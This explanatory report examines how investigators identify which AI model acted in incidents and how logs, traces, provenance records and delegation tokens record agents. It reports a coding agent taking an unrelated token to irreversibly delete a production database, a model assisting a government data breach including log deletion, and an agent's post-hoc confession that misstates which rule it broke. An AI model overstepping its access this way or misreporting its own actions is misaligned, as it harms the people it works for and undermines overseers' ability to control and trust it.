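Unlike Shambaugh, investigators in the Mexican case had a record of conversations between the attacker and a model. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found it while testing new ways to look for attacks in progress. The record included long conversations with Claude about breaking into government systems, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit said the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Check Point (2026), a security company, says the attacker breached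 nine agencies and that researchers learned what had happened only by recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

The evidence that Claude took part is strong because it comes from both ends of the conversation. Gambit had the attacker's copy, and Anthropic could check its own records. An Anthropic representative said the company had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines one victim more closely, a municipal water utility where Dragos judged Claude to have been the "primary technical executor". However, Dragos was assisting Gambit's investigation, so its judgement is better treated as a second expert reading than as a separate source.

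The version of Claude is less clear. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* names the tools as Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is a model, but Claude Code is Anthropic's coding harness and can run on different Claude models. Anthropic's representative mentioned Claude Opus 4.6 only as a newer model with better protection against misuse, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the model used in the attack.

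The companies also disagree about OpenAI's part. Gambit said the attacker turned to ChatGPT for advice whenever Claude ran into problems or needed more information. OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its usage policies, that its tools had refused them, and that it had banned the accounts. Both statements could be true if ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests and answered others that looked like ordinary technical questions. Investigators could check this by comparing the recovered material with OpenAI's logs for the banned accounts.

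Some of the reported victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the breach. The attacker's files aren't conclusive, because a model may report success when a command has failed, but a stolen document that exists only in one agency's systems would be strong evidence that the agency was breached. An agency's failure to find traces is only weak evidence that it wasn't breached, since the attacker had asked Claude about deleting logs.

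Reports also disagree on how many people were behind the attack. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Gambit did not attribute the attack to any known group and did not think a foreign government was involved. The banned user accounts may contain payment or contact details, but those details can be false, and only the two AI companies have them.

Check Point Research (2026) compares the Mexican case with an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic detected the earlier campaign only by monitoring its own service. It published no technical traces that others could look for, and independent researchers disputed its account. A developer is in the best position to know that its own model took part, but when only the developer has the evidence, outsiders have to trust its account. In the Mexican case, outsiders had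 their own evidence, which the developer largely confirmed.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links Gambit's findings to reported activity in June 2026, in which attackers again used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1. Its evidence includes web certificates that the attackers obtained in February, April and June, the last two for the same server. The shared server is good evidence that the same people were active in April and June, but it doesn't show which model they were using, since they could change models at any time.

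### A known model and a disputed cause

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the fullest account of the damage.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

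Crane stresses which model was used because Cursor can also choose one automatically. PocketOS had selected Opus 4.6, the most expensive option, so a vendor could not blame a cheaper model. This identifies only the requested model, and a record from Cursor or Anthropic would be needed to confirm which model was served. Railway could not have supplied that record. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway's system treated the request just like one from an ordinary automated script. The token was valid, and the published command contained nothing that identified an agent or a model.

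The two companies agree on the sequence of events but not on what was wrong. Crane writes that every Railway token can in effect do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but concedes that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Based on Railway's documentation, Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the database. Abdelwahab says that they only appeared to be gone and that Railway kept further copies elsewhere. Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April update reproduced by Tom's Hardware.

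That settled the dispute about backups, but responsibility is still disputed. Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and leaves the model's share of the blame for later. Abdelwahab stresses that the agent decided on its own to delete something, and that it used an old route into Railway's system without the 48-hour delay that applied on the dashboard. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

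Both can be right, because the harm had several necessary causes. The database would have survived if the token had had narrower permissions, if PocketOS had not left it where the agent could read it, if Cursor had blocked the command, or if the model had asked Crane first. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion. More logs would not help determine which of these failures matters most, since nobody disputes that all of them occurred. It would help to put other models in the same situation many times and count how often they delete the volume. If most did, replacing Opus 4.6 would do little to prevent a repeat.

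### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The text is much weaker evidence than a human confession because the model has no memory of the deletion. It generates an answer from the input the harness provides, including the transcript and the wording of the question, so the answer may be plausible without describing what produced the action. For example, an angry question about broken rules may well produce an answer that lists broken rules.

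Parts of the confession can still be checked against other records. It quotes a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", and Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. But git is a program that tracks changes to code, so deleting a storage volume at Railway is not a git command. The agent's claim to have broken the rule is therefore doubtful, although it plainly acted against the rule's spirit. An investigator who relied on the confession might conclude that the model had ignored a clear instruction, when the instruction may not have covered the case.

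MJ Rathbun's remarks about its operator were even less reliable. In a GitHub comment, it said that after the attack on Shambaugh, its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments. It also said that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on the comment.

### How incident databases record the model

Public databases that collect reports of harm from AI are a poor guide to how often a particular model was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, on MJ Rathbun, includes "Unknown large language model" in a general list of "implicated AI systems", alongside OpenClaw, GitHub, the soul document and even matplotlib, the charting library affected by the incident. Four of the six reports behind the entry are Shambaugh's posts, and another is a retraction notice from the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter had used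 AI to fabricate quotations from him.

The AI Incident Database entry for PocketOS has the same kind of list, which includes Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor and Railway's interface. It fairly labels all of them "alleged", but a reader cannot tell from the list whether a model's name came from a customer's settings, a developer's log or a journalist's guess.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news reports and labels much of its text as AI-generated. Its summary *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) names Claude and "at times" ChatGPT, then says that "the AI systems" wrote attack scripts, without distinguishing between them. Gambit had said that Claude wrote the scripts and ChatGPT gave advice, and OpenAI denied that its tools had complied at all. A count of incidents by model based on this summary would attribute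 the same act to both companies' products.

The monitor also simplifies the causes of incidents. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm directly to the agent's "autonomous decision", although Crane and Railway both described failures outside the agent.

Counts by model would be misleading even if every entry were accurate. A model is listed in a database when a customer names it, as Crane did, when its developer discloses misuse, or when an attacker leaves conversations where researchers can find them. The attack on Shambaugh isn't counted against any model because the operator never said which model wrote it. A developer that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds may therefore appear to have a worse record than one that does neither.

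## What logs and traces record, and what they leave out

Most software keeps a log, a list of timed entries about what a program did. In the invoice example, the retailer and vendors B, C and D each have a log, but nothing in one company's log points to the matching entry in another's. Engineers solve this with a trace, which gives related entries in different logs a shared identifier. An investigator with a complete trace could follow the false invoice from the retailer to Rowan. But the trace may be incomplete, and the part that remains may not contain the model's name.

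### How a trace works

When the purchasing agent receives the invoice, its tracing software generates a random number, the trace identifier. The software records each step as a span, an entry with start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the step that led to it. When the agent calls another company, it sends the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier with the request. The other company's software records its own spans under the same trace and passes the identifiers on with any calls it makes.

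The common format for sending these identifiers comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard for the web. Each request carries a line called traceparent, for example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two characters give the format version, the next 32 are the trace identifier, and the next 16 identify the calling span. The last two hold flags. The standard defines only one flag, which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the request.

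With short numbers in place of the real identifiers, the invoice trace looks like this:

| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Retailer | The purchasing agent starts work on the invoice |
| 2 | 1 | Retailer | It asks vendor B to verify the invoice |
| 3 | 2 | Vendor B | The checking agent accepts the task |
| 4 | 3 | Vendor B | It requests Maple through the gateway |
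| 5 | 4 | Vendor C | The gateway tries Maple and gets a rate-limit error |
| 6 | 4 | Vendor C | The gateway sends the prompt to Rowan, which answers |
| 7 | 1 | Retailer | Linden requests a payment |
| 8 | 1 | Retailer | The harness calls the payment tool |
| 9 | 8 | Vendor D | The tool transfers $48,000 |

If vendor B's software ignores the identifier it receives and generates a new one, spans 3 to 6 belong to a second trace, in which span 3 has no parent. A search for the retailer's identifier then finds spans 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, but none of the work that led to vendor B's verdict. Neither trace looks damaged, so an investigator may not notice the gap. The two companies could still match their records by the Agent2Agent task number, if both kept it, or by comparing timestamps and text.

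This can happen even when Vendor B is careful. Under the W3C standard, software should start a new trace when it cannot read the version of an incoming traceparent. A company may also be reluctant to organise its records around a number that an outsider chose.

Traces also have gaps because companies record only some requests. Recording everything becomes too expensive under heavy load, according to W3C, which gives the example of keeping one trace in 100 at random. If the retailer and vendors B, C and D each did this independently, the chance that all four kept a given trace would be one in 100 million. If the vendors followed the retailer's flag, the chance would be one in 100, but the flag is only a recommendation. A company can instead wait for the outcome and keep the unusual traces. This works well for crashes and slow requests, but it would probably have missed the false invoice, which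 looked like a routine success.

### What crosses company boundaries

Even when a trace is unbroken, only identifiers pass from one company to the next. Each company keeps the spans it recorded, so the retailer would still have to ask vendor C for span 6, but it could ask about one particular request.

W3C's format has a second line, tracestate, where each tracing system can add an entry, with the newest first. It is a poor record of the delegation chain because a system that handles the request twice overwrites its first entry, and if the line gets too long, software removes very long entries and then the oldest ones.

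Agent2Agent messages usually travel over HTTP, so agents can attach a traceparent header to them, as with any web request. The header connects the records but does not add the model's name to what the caller receives.

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its maintainers have adopted a convention for putting trace identifiers in each message's metadata. They wanted every implementation to use the same field names because mismatched names would break traces. *Distributed Tracing For MCP*, a talk summary on Sessionize, dates the version of the specification with this convention to 28 July 2026.

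Software support for these identifiers is uneven. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby SDK passes them through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, patches private parts of the 1.x Python package to link the two sides of a call, while version 2.x of the package carries the identifiers without patching. Vendor D could therefore accept a traceparent with the payment request and never store it.

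These identifiers also travel only from the caller to the company it calls, as does the field in MCP's convention for extra context, such as a conversation number. Rowan's name first appears at the far end of the chain, so it has to come back with the answer, and in the example vendor B discarded it there.

### Fields for the model

A span contains the served model only if the software fills in that field. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the requested model whenever its name is available but only recommends recording the served model. The suggested title of a span also uses the requested model. Span 4 would therefore appear in a list as "chat Maple" even if one of its fields contained "Rowan", and an investigator who read only the titles would identify the wrong model.

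The conventions require the provider's name but state that it may differ from the actual provider, because software written for one company's interface can often reach other companies' models. The answer's own identifier, which the conventions recommend recording, may be more useful. If vendor B had kept it, vendor C could have looked up that answer.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to another company's agent. It has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the model requested and the model served. The retailer's software can fill in only what vendor B discloses, so span 2 would probably contain the checking agent's name but no model name.

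The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry tells existing software not to switch to the newer conventions by default. Two companies in a chain may therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

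### From calls to provenance

A trace shows which step called which, but not what information a step relied on. The invoice trace contains vendor B's check and Linden's payment request, but an investigator cannot tell from it whether Linden would have paid without the check.

Provenance records are meant to fill this gap. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes the three kinds of item in the main standard, W3C PROV: entities (data), activities (processes), and agents (the people or software responsible for activities). In the invoice example, the check is an activity, and the page it used and the verdict it generated are entities. If the record listed only page one as an input, an investigator could see that the second page, with the fraudster's account number, never reached the check. That would point to vendor A's bug, which the list of calls does not reveal.

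In PROV, "agent" covers more than AI agents. A record could name vendor B's checking agent as responsible without mentioning Rowan and still be valid PROV. *PROV-AGENT* extends the standard to AI agents that steer workflows, because earlier extensions for multi-agent systems predate these agents and lack their core concepts.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, sorts the relations that agent records need into three groups by how well PROV expresses them. PROV already covers "use", "generate" and "derive", and has weaker forms of four others, such as "depend on" and "trigger". It cannot directly express "support" and "contradict", because these depend on comparing the content of a claim with that of the evidence. Software can automatically record that Rowan's verdict derives from page one, but someone has to read both to decide whether page one supports the verdict.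 If a model does the reading, its mistakes enter the record.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the flow of information separate from that of authority. In the invoice example, the retailer gave the purchasing agent authority to pay, which the agent used at the payment tool. The information behind the payment passed through vendor B, the gateway and Rowan. A complete record of who authorised the payment could therefore omit the model that approved the invoice.

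### Five tests of a record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The examples below are from the invoice case.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Does the record include the amount and the receiving account? |
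| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Does it include Maple's failure and the switch to Rowan? |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Did an approved model check the invoice? |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Do the records connect the verdict to the retailer's task? |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Could vendor C have changed "Rowan" to "Maple" unnoticed? |

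Nian and colleagues give each condition two measures because a record can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a log may contain every payment but omit the receiving accounts. They also prove that if a software-checkable rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent followed the rule, however many events they cover. Suppose the retailer allows only approved models to check invoices, and Maple is approved but Rowan is not. If the records omit the served model's name, whether the agent complied is "undecidable" from those records.

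Responsibility attribution is closest to the question of which model acted. Its two measures use a chain that starts with whatever carried out an action and runs back to the person or organisation that began the task:

- Attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions
- Attribution chain depth = links recovered across all actions ÷ all relevant actions

The recovered depth includes only links in an unbroken run from the start of the chain. If the records don't identify what carried out the action, the depth is zero, even if they contain everything else.

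The invoice example has four relevant actions. Linden counts here as part of the purchasing agent, and Rowan as a separate link because it sits behind a gateway:

- Delegation: purchasing agent, retailer (2 links)
- Model request: checking agent, purchasing agent, retailer (3 links)
- Verdict: Rowan, gateway, checking agent, purchasing agent, retailer (5 links)
- Payment: payment tool, purchasing agent, retailer (3 links)

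The scores depend on whether vendor B continues the retailer's trace and whether vendor C hands over its records. The investigator has the other companies' records in every case.

| Vendor B's trace | Vendor C's records | Links recovered, in the order above | Completeness | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | No | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 2/4 = 50% | 1.50 |
| New | Yes | 2, 1, 3, 3 | 2/4 = 50% | 2.25 |
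| Continued | No | 2, 3, 0, 3 | 3/4 = 75% | 2.00 |
| Continued | Yes | 2, 3, 5, 3 | 4/4 = 100% | 3.25 |

The third row has a higher completeness score than the second, even though only the second identifies Rowan. Attribution completeness gives every action equal weight and no credit for a partial chain, so a company could truthfully report 75% while missing the name of the one model an investigator needs to identify. Average depth ranks these two rows correctly, but it also combines all actions into one number. A company that wants to know whether it could identify a model after an incident should measure how often its records contain the served model.

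For evidence integrity, Nian and colleagues define four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, but no cryptography ties its entries together.
- Level 2: each entry includes a hash that links it to the others, so a change breaks the later links.
- Level 3: the entries also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can check.

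Even a level 3 log is reliable only if an outsider has kept an earlier copy or hash, and it can still contain entries that were false when written. Signing an old log doesn't show whether it was changed before it was signed.

### Evidence that better records are feasible

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they developed themselves. In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's input without checking it.

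These figures are weak evidence about logging, because the scan looked for security flaws. The argument for using them is that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The count may also include many false alarms, since the program placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, it classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. The 617 findings in the six projects are not a count of confirmed flaws, though their false-positive rate could be much lower than OpenClaw's.

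The second, more useful result comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-linked record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

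Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep signed records of tool calls. But Aegis records only what directly carried out a call and the session it belonged to, not the full delegation chain. In the invoice example, the retailer could have an excellent record of the payment request with no information about Rowan. Nian and colleagues list full-chain records and joint audits by several companies as unsolved problems.

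When logs are missing, an auditor can use a method called implicit execution tracing to estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint text. Each agent's word choices carry a faint statistical signal tied to a secret key, which the auditor must have. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' contributions, but not which agents had communicated with each other.

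After the researchers stripped all agent identifiers, their method's attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the methods they compared it with scored at most 4.2%. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right between 17% and 25% of the time. The result is impressive only if random guessing would score lower than that on the researchers' measure, as the other methods' low scores suggest.

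This method would help only if someone had set it up before the harm. Vendor B would have needed a model service that added the signal and a registry that linked the key to Rowan. The signal identifies an agent, so if the checking agent used one key for all its models, the auditor would still not know which model had answered.

### Surveys of companies' tracing

The most widely quoted figure on current practice is that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions. It comes from an online survey that 285 IT and security professionals answered in September and October 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran the survey and analysed the results. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

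The 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system across all environments". Strata Identity's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for those who can trace actions to a "human sponsor". The second wording is stricter because it excludes actions traced only to a system, such as a scheduled program. If the survey question was closer to the first wording, fewer than 28% may be able to trace actions to a person.

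*Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that 31% of 285 respondents said they could trace an action back to an agent after the event. Random error alone would be about five percentage points either way, and the announcement does not describe a random sample. Respondents were also judging their own systems, probably without having tried to trace a real incident. In the same survey, 21% had a real-time inventory of their agents, and 44% used or planned to use fixed keys, like the treasurer's key in the invoice example. These answers are at least consistent with weak tracing.

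Two more surveys from the same body suggest weak control. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the figure at 68%. The other found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response could take days. The security companies Aembit and Zenity commissioned these surveys, so all three sponsors had a commercial interest in the problem. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments where people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, limit them to what that person had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

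These figures don't cover models, so an organisation could belong to the 28% and still not know which model its agent used. The Cloud Security Alliance separately recommends tying each important action to the agent, the person or system that started it, the authorisation and the environment, but it does not list the model.

### The case for fuller records

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that companies should keep much more than a list of calls, mainly because parts that each passed their own safety review can still cause harm in combination. Each company can then blame another, and no record shows how the parts produced the harm together. They want records that measure each party's contribution, let others verify it, and are available early enough for someone to intervene.

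Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised and all else stayed the same where possible. Suppose a false invoice like this one gets paid 95% of the time with vendor A's bug and 15% of the time without it. If the bug remains but Maple replaces Rowan, the figure is still 95%. Vendor A's contribution is then 0.80, and Rowan's is zero compared with Maple. Investigators must also decide what "neutralised" means, because comparing Rowan with no check at all could give a different answer.

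Investigators could estimate such figures by replaying the check many times with one thing changed. They would need the full prompt, the settings and the exact model. This is a good reason to record content as well as names, because investigators cannot tell from the served model's name alone whether the model affected the result.

Hu and colleagues go too far in calling explicit provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents without a shared trace, and in the PocketOS case both sides agreed on what happened but disagreed about who was to blame. Better records would have sped up the intrusion inquiry but might not have settled the PocketOS dispute.

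### Privacy, secrecy and storage

Prompts and answers are also the most sensitive part of a record. OpenTelemetry makes recording them optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal information. An older version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any software that captures them to offer a way to turn capture off, and gives privacy as the first reason. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction and restricted access but have not shown that the remaining records would be good enough for an audit.

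Fuller records can also expose trade secrets. Most of what vendor B sells may be its instructions to the model, and vendor C may not want competitors to know how it chooses between models. Even bare identifiers reveal some information. A draft for network-management software from the IETF (2024), an internet standards body, warns that trace headers could help outsiders infer a map of a network.

The storage space logs need depends heavily on how a company records content. A harness usually sends the conversation so far with each new call to the model. If each of 100 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens, but the inputs to all the calls total 10.1 million. At about four bytes per token, recording every input in full takes roughly 40 megabytes, while storing each new piece of text once takes less than one megabyte.

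Recording the served model's name has almost none of these drawbacks. The name takes a few dozen bytes, contains no personal data and reveals little beyond the choice of supplier. Companies could record it for every call, along with the answer's identifier and the trace identifier, and keep all three longer than the content. This would be a sensible minimum where the law does not already require logs.

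Companies could also keep a hash of each prompt after deleting the text, so that anyone who still had a copy could prove what the model received. An ordinary hash would not always protect privacy, because someone could hash every likely bank account number and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that number secret until an investigator needs it. If every copy of the prompt is gone, though, nobody can recover the text from the hash or repeat the check.

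## Tokens and receipts that name the acting agent

In the invoice example, vendor D's log names only the treasurer, whose key the purchasing agent used. A delegation token would name the agent as well. An action receipt is a signed record of an action that someone authorised or that an agent carried out. Tokens and receipts can both be good evidence of which agent acted and under whose authority, but they rarely show which model made the decision.

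### Delegation and impersonation

Many proposals for delegation tokens build on OAuth, the system that the stolen Drift tokens belonged to. An authorisation server issues and signs a token, and the service that receives it checks the signature and what the token permits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another when it needs to call a further service. This standard, which engineers usually call RFC 8693, dates from January 2020, well before companies were running chains of AI agents.

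Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for a program to act for a person. An impersonation token names only the person, so the service cannot tell the program from the person, while a delegation token names both. To request a delegation token, the program presents a subject token for the person and an actor token for itself. The authorisation server decides whether to put both names in the new token, so a company's logs may show only the person's name even if the company follows the standard.

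Suppose vendor B's checking agent needs to look up the supplier in the retailer's own database. The purchasing agent gets a token that names it as acting for the treasurer, and passes this on with the task. The checking agent sends it to the retailer's authorisation server, together with a token for itself, and receives a new token with these main contents:

```
{
  "aud": "https://suppliers.retailer.example",
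  "sub": "treasurer@retailer.example",
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent.vendor-b.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent.retailer.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" claim names the service that should accept the token, "sub" names the person whose authority it carries, and "scope" lists what it permits. The outer "act" claim names the current actor, the checking agent. The "act" claim nested inside it names the agent that acted before the checking agent. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested.

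The supplier database may use only the main fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow the lookup. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", so the database must ignore the purchasing agent in that decision.

The payment token would list the purchasing agent as its only actor, since that agent requests the payment itself. The checking agent supplied only a verdict, so this token would not lead an investigator to vendor B or Rowan.

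### Missing actors and false chains

Access does not depend on earlier actors, so a token that omits one works as well as a complete token. An agent in the middle of a chain can't edit a signed token without breaking the signature, but it can avoid being named. If the purchasing agent passed on the treasurer's original token instead of exchanging it, the checking agent's new token would name only the checking agent. If the checking agent used the purchasing agent's token without exchanging it, the database would record that the purchasing agent looked up the supplier. Both omissions are possible because many OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them, and neither token would show that an agent was missing.

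Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for building, preserving or checking the chain. They propose six profiles, or sets of rules. Four let the authorisation server hide some or all of the earlier actors, since a company may not want every recipient to learn who its suppliers are. All six give the task an identifier that stays the same through each exchange. An investigator who finds an incomplete chain could use this identifier to ask the authorisation server for the rest.

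A chain can also contain too many entries. Binula, a developer, asked the OAuth mailing list what to do when one agent exchanges a token twice and so appears twice in the chain. The standard does not address this, so the number of entries is not a reliable count of the agents. More seriously, Chhaya argues in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note from February 2026, that a dishonest agent could obtain a validly signed token showing a handoff that never happened, because nobody signs the nested entries individually.

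The obvious remedy is for each actor to sign its own step. Three of the profiles from Prasad and colleagues require this, and *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each handoff. If someone had kept the proofs, investigators would then have better evidence that a named agent took part. The name may still be of little help in determining what kind of actor it was. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors, so "purchasing-agent" could be an AI agent or an ordinary script.

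### How a delegation receipt works

A token may show that the treasurer let an agent act, but not what the treasurer thought the agent would do. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a signed record of this. In the invoice example, the treasurer would be the user and the retailer would be the operator. The process has six steps:

1. The operator shows the user the agent's instructions, along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time limits.
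2. The user reviews them and signs a receipt that contains the limits and a hash of the instructions.
3. Software submits the receipt to an append-only log.
4. The log returns a timestamp and a proof that it contains the receipt.
5. Before each action, the agent's software runs up to 15 checks. These include whether the user has revoked the receipt, whether it permits the action, and whether the instructions still match the hash.
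6. The agent signs a log entry with the type of action, its destination, a hash of its contents and the hash of the receipt that authorised it.

The user's receipt covers a range of actions, while the entry in step 6 is a receipt for one action. The software must also log the actions it refuses. These entries could help investigators because an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction may try several forbidden actions before it finds a permitted one.

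If the retailer changed the agent's instructions after the treasurer signed, the hashes would no longer match. The mismatch would protect the treasurer if the retailer later blamed them for the agent's behaviour. But the retailer runs the software that compares the hashes, and could give that software one set of instructions and the model another. Nelson claimed in April 2026 that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". By June, the claim was only that it "reduces reliance" on the operator, which is more accurate.

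The fraudulent payment could have passed all these checks. If the treasurer's receipt permitted payments in general, it covered the $48,000 transfer, and the log would contain good evidence that the treasurer had authorised the agent to pay and that the agent had paid. A receipt that listed the approved bank accounts would have blocked the transfer, but the treasurer would have had to sign a new one for every new supplier and might soon have stopped reading them.

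### Narrower receipts for sub-agents

In Nelson's scheme, an agent that delegates part of its task issues a new receipt that refers to its own. The user does not need to sign again, because the sub-agent must have less authority than the agent that appointed it. Every permission must fall within the parent receipt, the full set must be smaller than the parent's, all the parent's prohibitions carry over, and the time window must fit inside the parent's. By default, a chain can have at most three handoffs before the user has to sign again.

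The purchasing agent might have permission to read supplier records and make payments, but it could give vendor B's checking agent permission only to read the records. If the checking agent then tried to make a payment, vendor D's software would refuse and log the attempt. An investigator could also follow the receipts from the checking agent back to the treasurer. All this depends on vendors B and D using the same protocol.

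The draft's check on the link between the two receipts needs repair. The orchestrator, here the purchasing agent, signs the link with its own key, but the verifier checks that signature against the public key in the parent receipt. If the treasurer signed the parent receipt, the check would pass only if the purchasing agent held the treasurer's private key, and then nobody could tell their signatures apart.

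### The commitment to a model

A receipt can also contain a commitment to a model, which comes closer than anything in RFC 8693 to naming the model that acted. The operator calculates it as follows, with H as the hash function:

commitment = H(model name, model version, hash of the system prompt, hash of the settings, hash of the receipt)

The agent's software recalculates this value just before the agent runs and blocks the run if the result differs from the original. Nelson treats a changed model name as malicious substitution. A new version under the same name counts as a provider's update, and by default the user has to approve it. The formula looks circular because the receipt contains the commitment and the commitment contains a hash of the receipt, so developers would have to leave the commitment out of that hash.

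A larger problem is that the name and version are only labels. Suppose vendor B commits to Maple. Its settings still list Maple when the software checks them, so the values match, but the gateway then sends the prompt to Rowan, and vendor B has a signed record of the wrong model. The check happens too early to catch the switch, because the served model's name arrives only with the answer. It would also miss a provider that altered a model without changing its name or version, as Anthropic originally planned to do for some Claude Fable 5 answers.

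Nelson's stricter option requires hardware attestation, which could tie the receipt to the model itself if the model runs on the attested machine. The prototype passes 1,305 of its developers' own tests, but it does not yet provide hardware attestation and checks the model with a software stand-in instead.

The protocol is far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and which expires after six months unless someone replaces it. Nelson, whose company Authproof sells a service based on the protocol, submitted it independently of any working group. Version 10, which appears to be the latest, dates from 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December.

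### Other ways to sign an agent's actions

The same action, such as publishing a file, may be a typed command in one company's agent and a tool call in another's. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a common certificate for both. Software fills in the certificate at five points: when it checks whether the action is allowed, opens a record, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for any approval, and records the outcome.

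In the invoice case, the note of assumptions in the payment's certificate could include "vendor B verified the invoice", which would lead investigators to the checking agent that the payment token leaves out. The certificate also shows whether a reviewer could have stopped the action or only received a report afterwards. Wang tested the design on 96 traces, expanded from 24 original cases, and found that it worked consistently across four types of agent software. The test did not measure whether investigators could identify the right agent or model.

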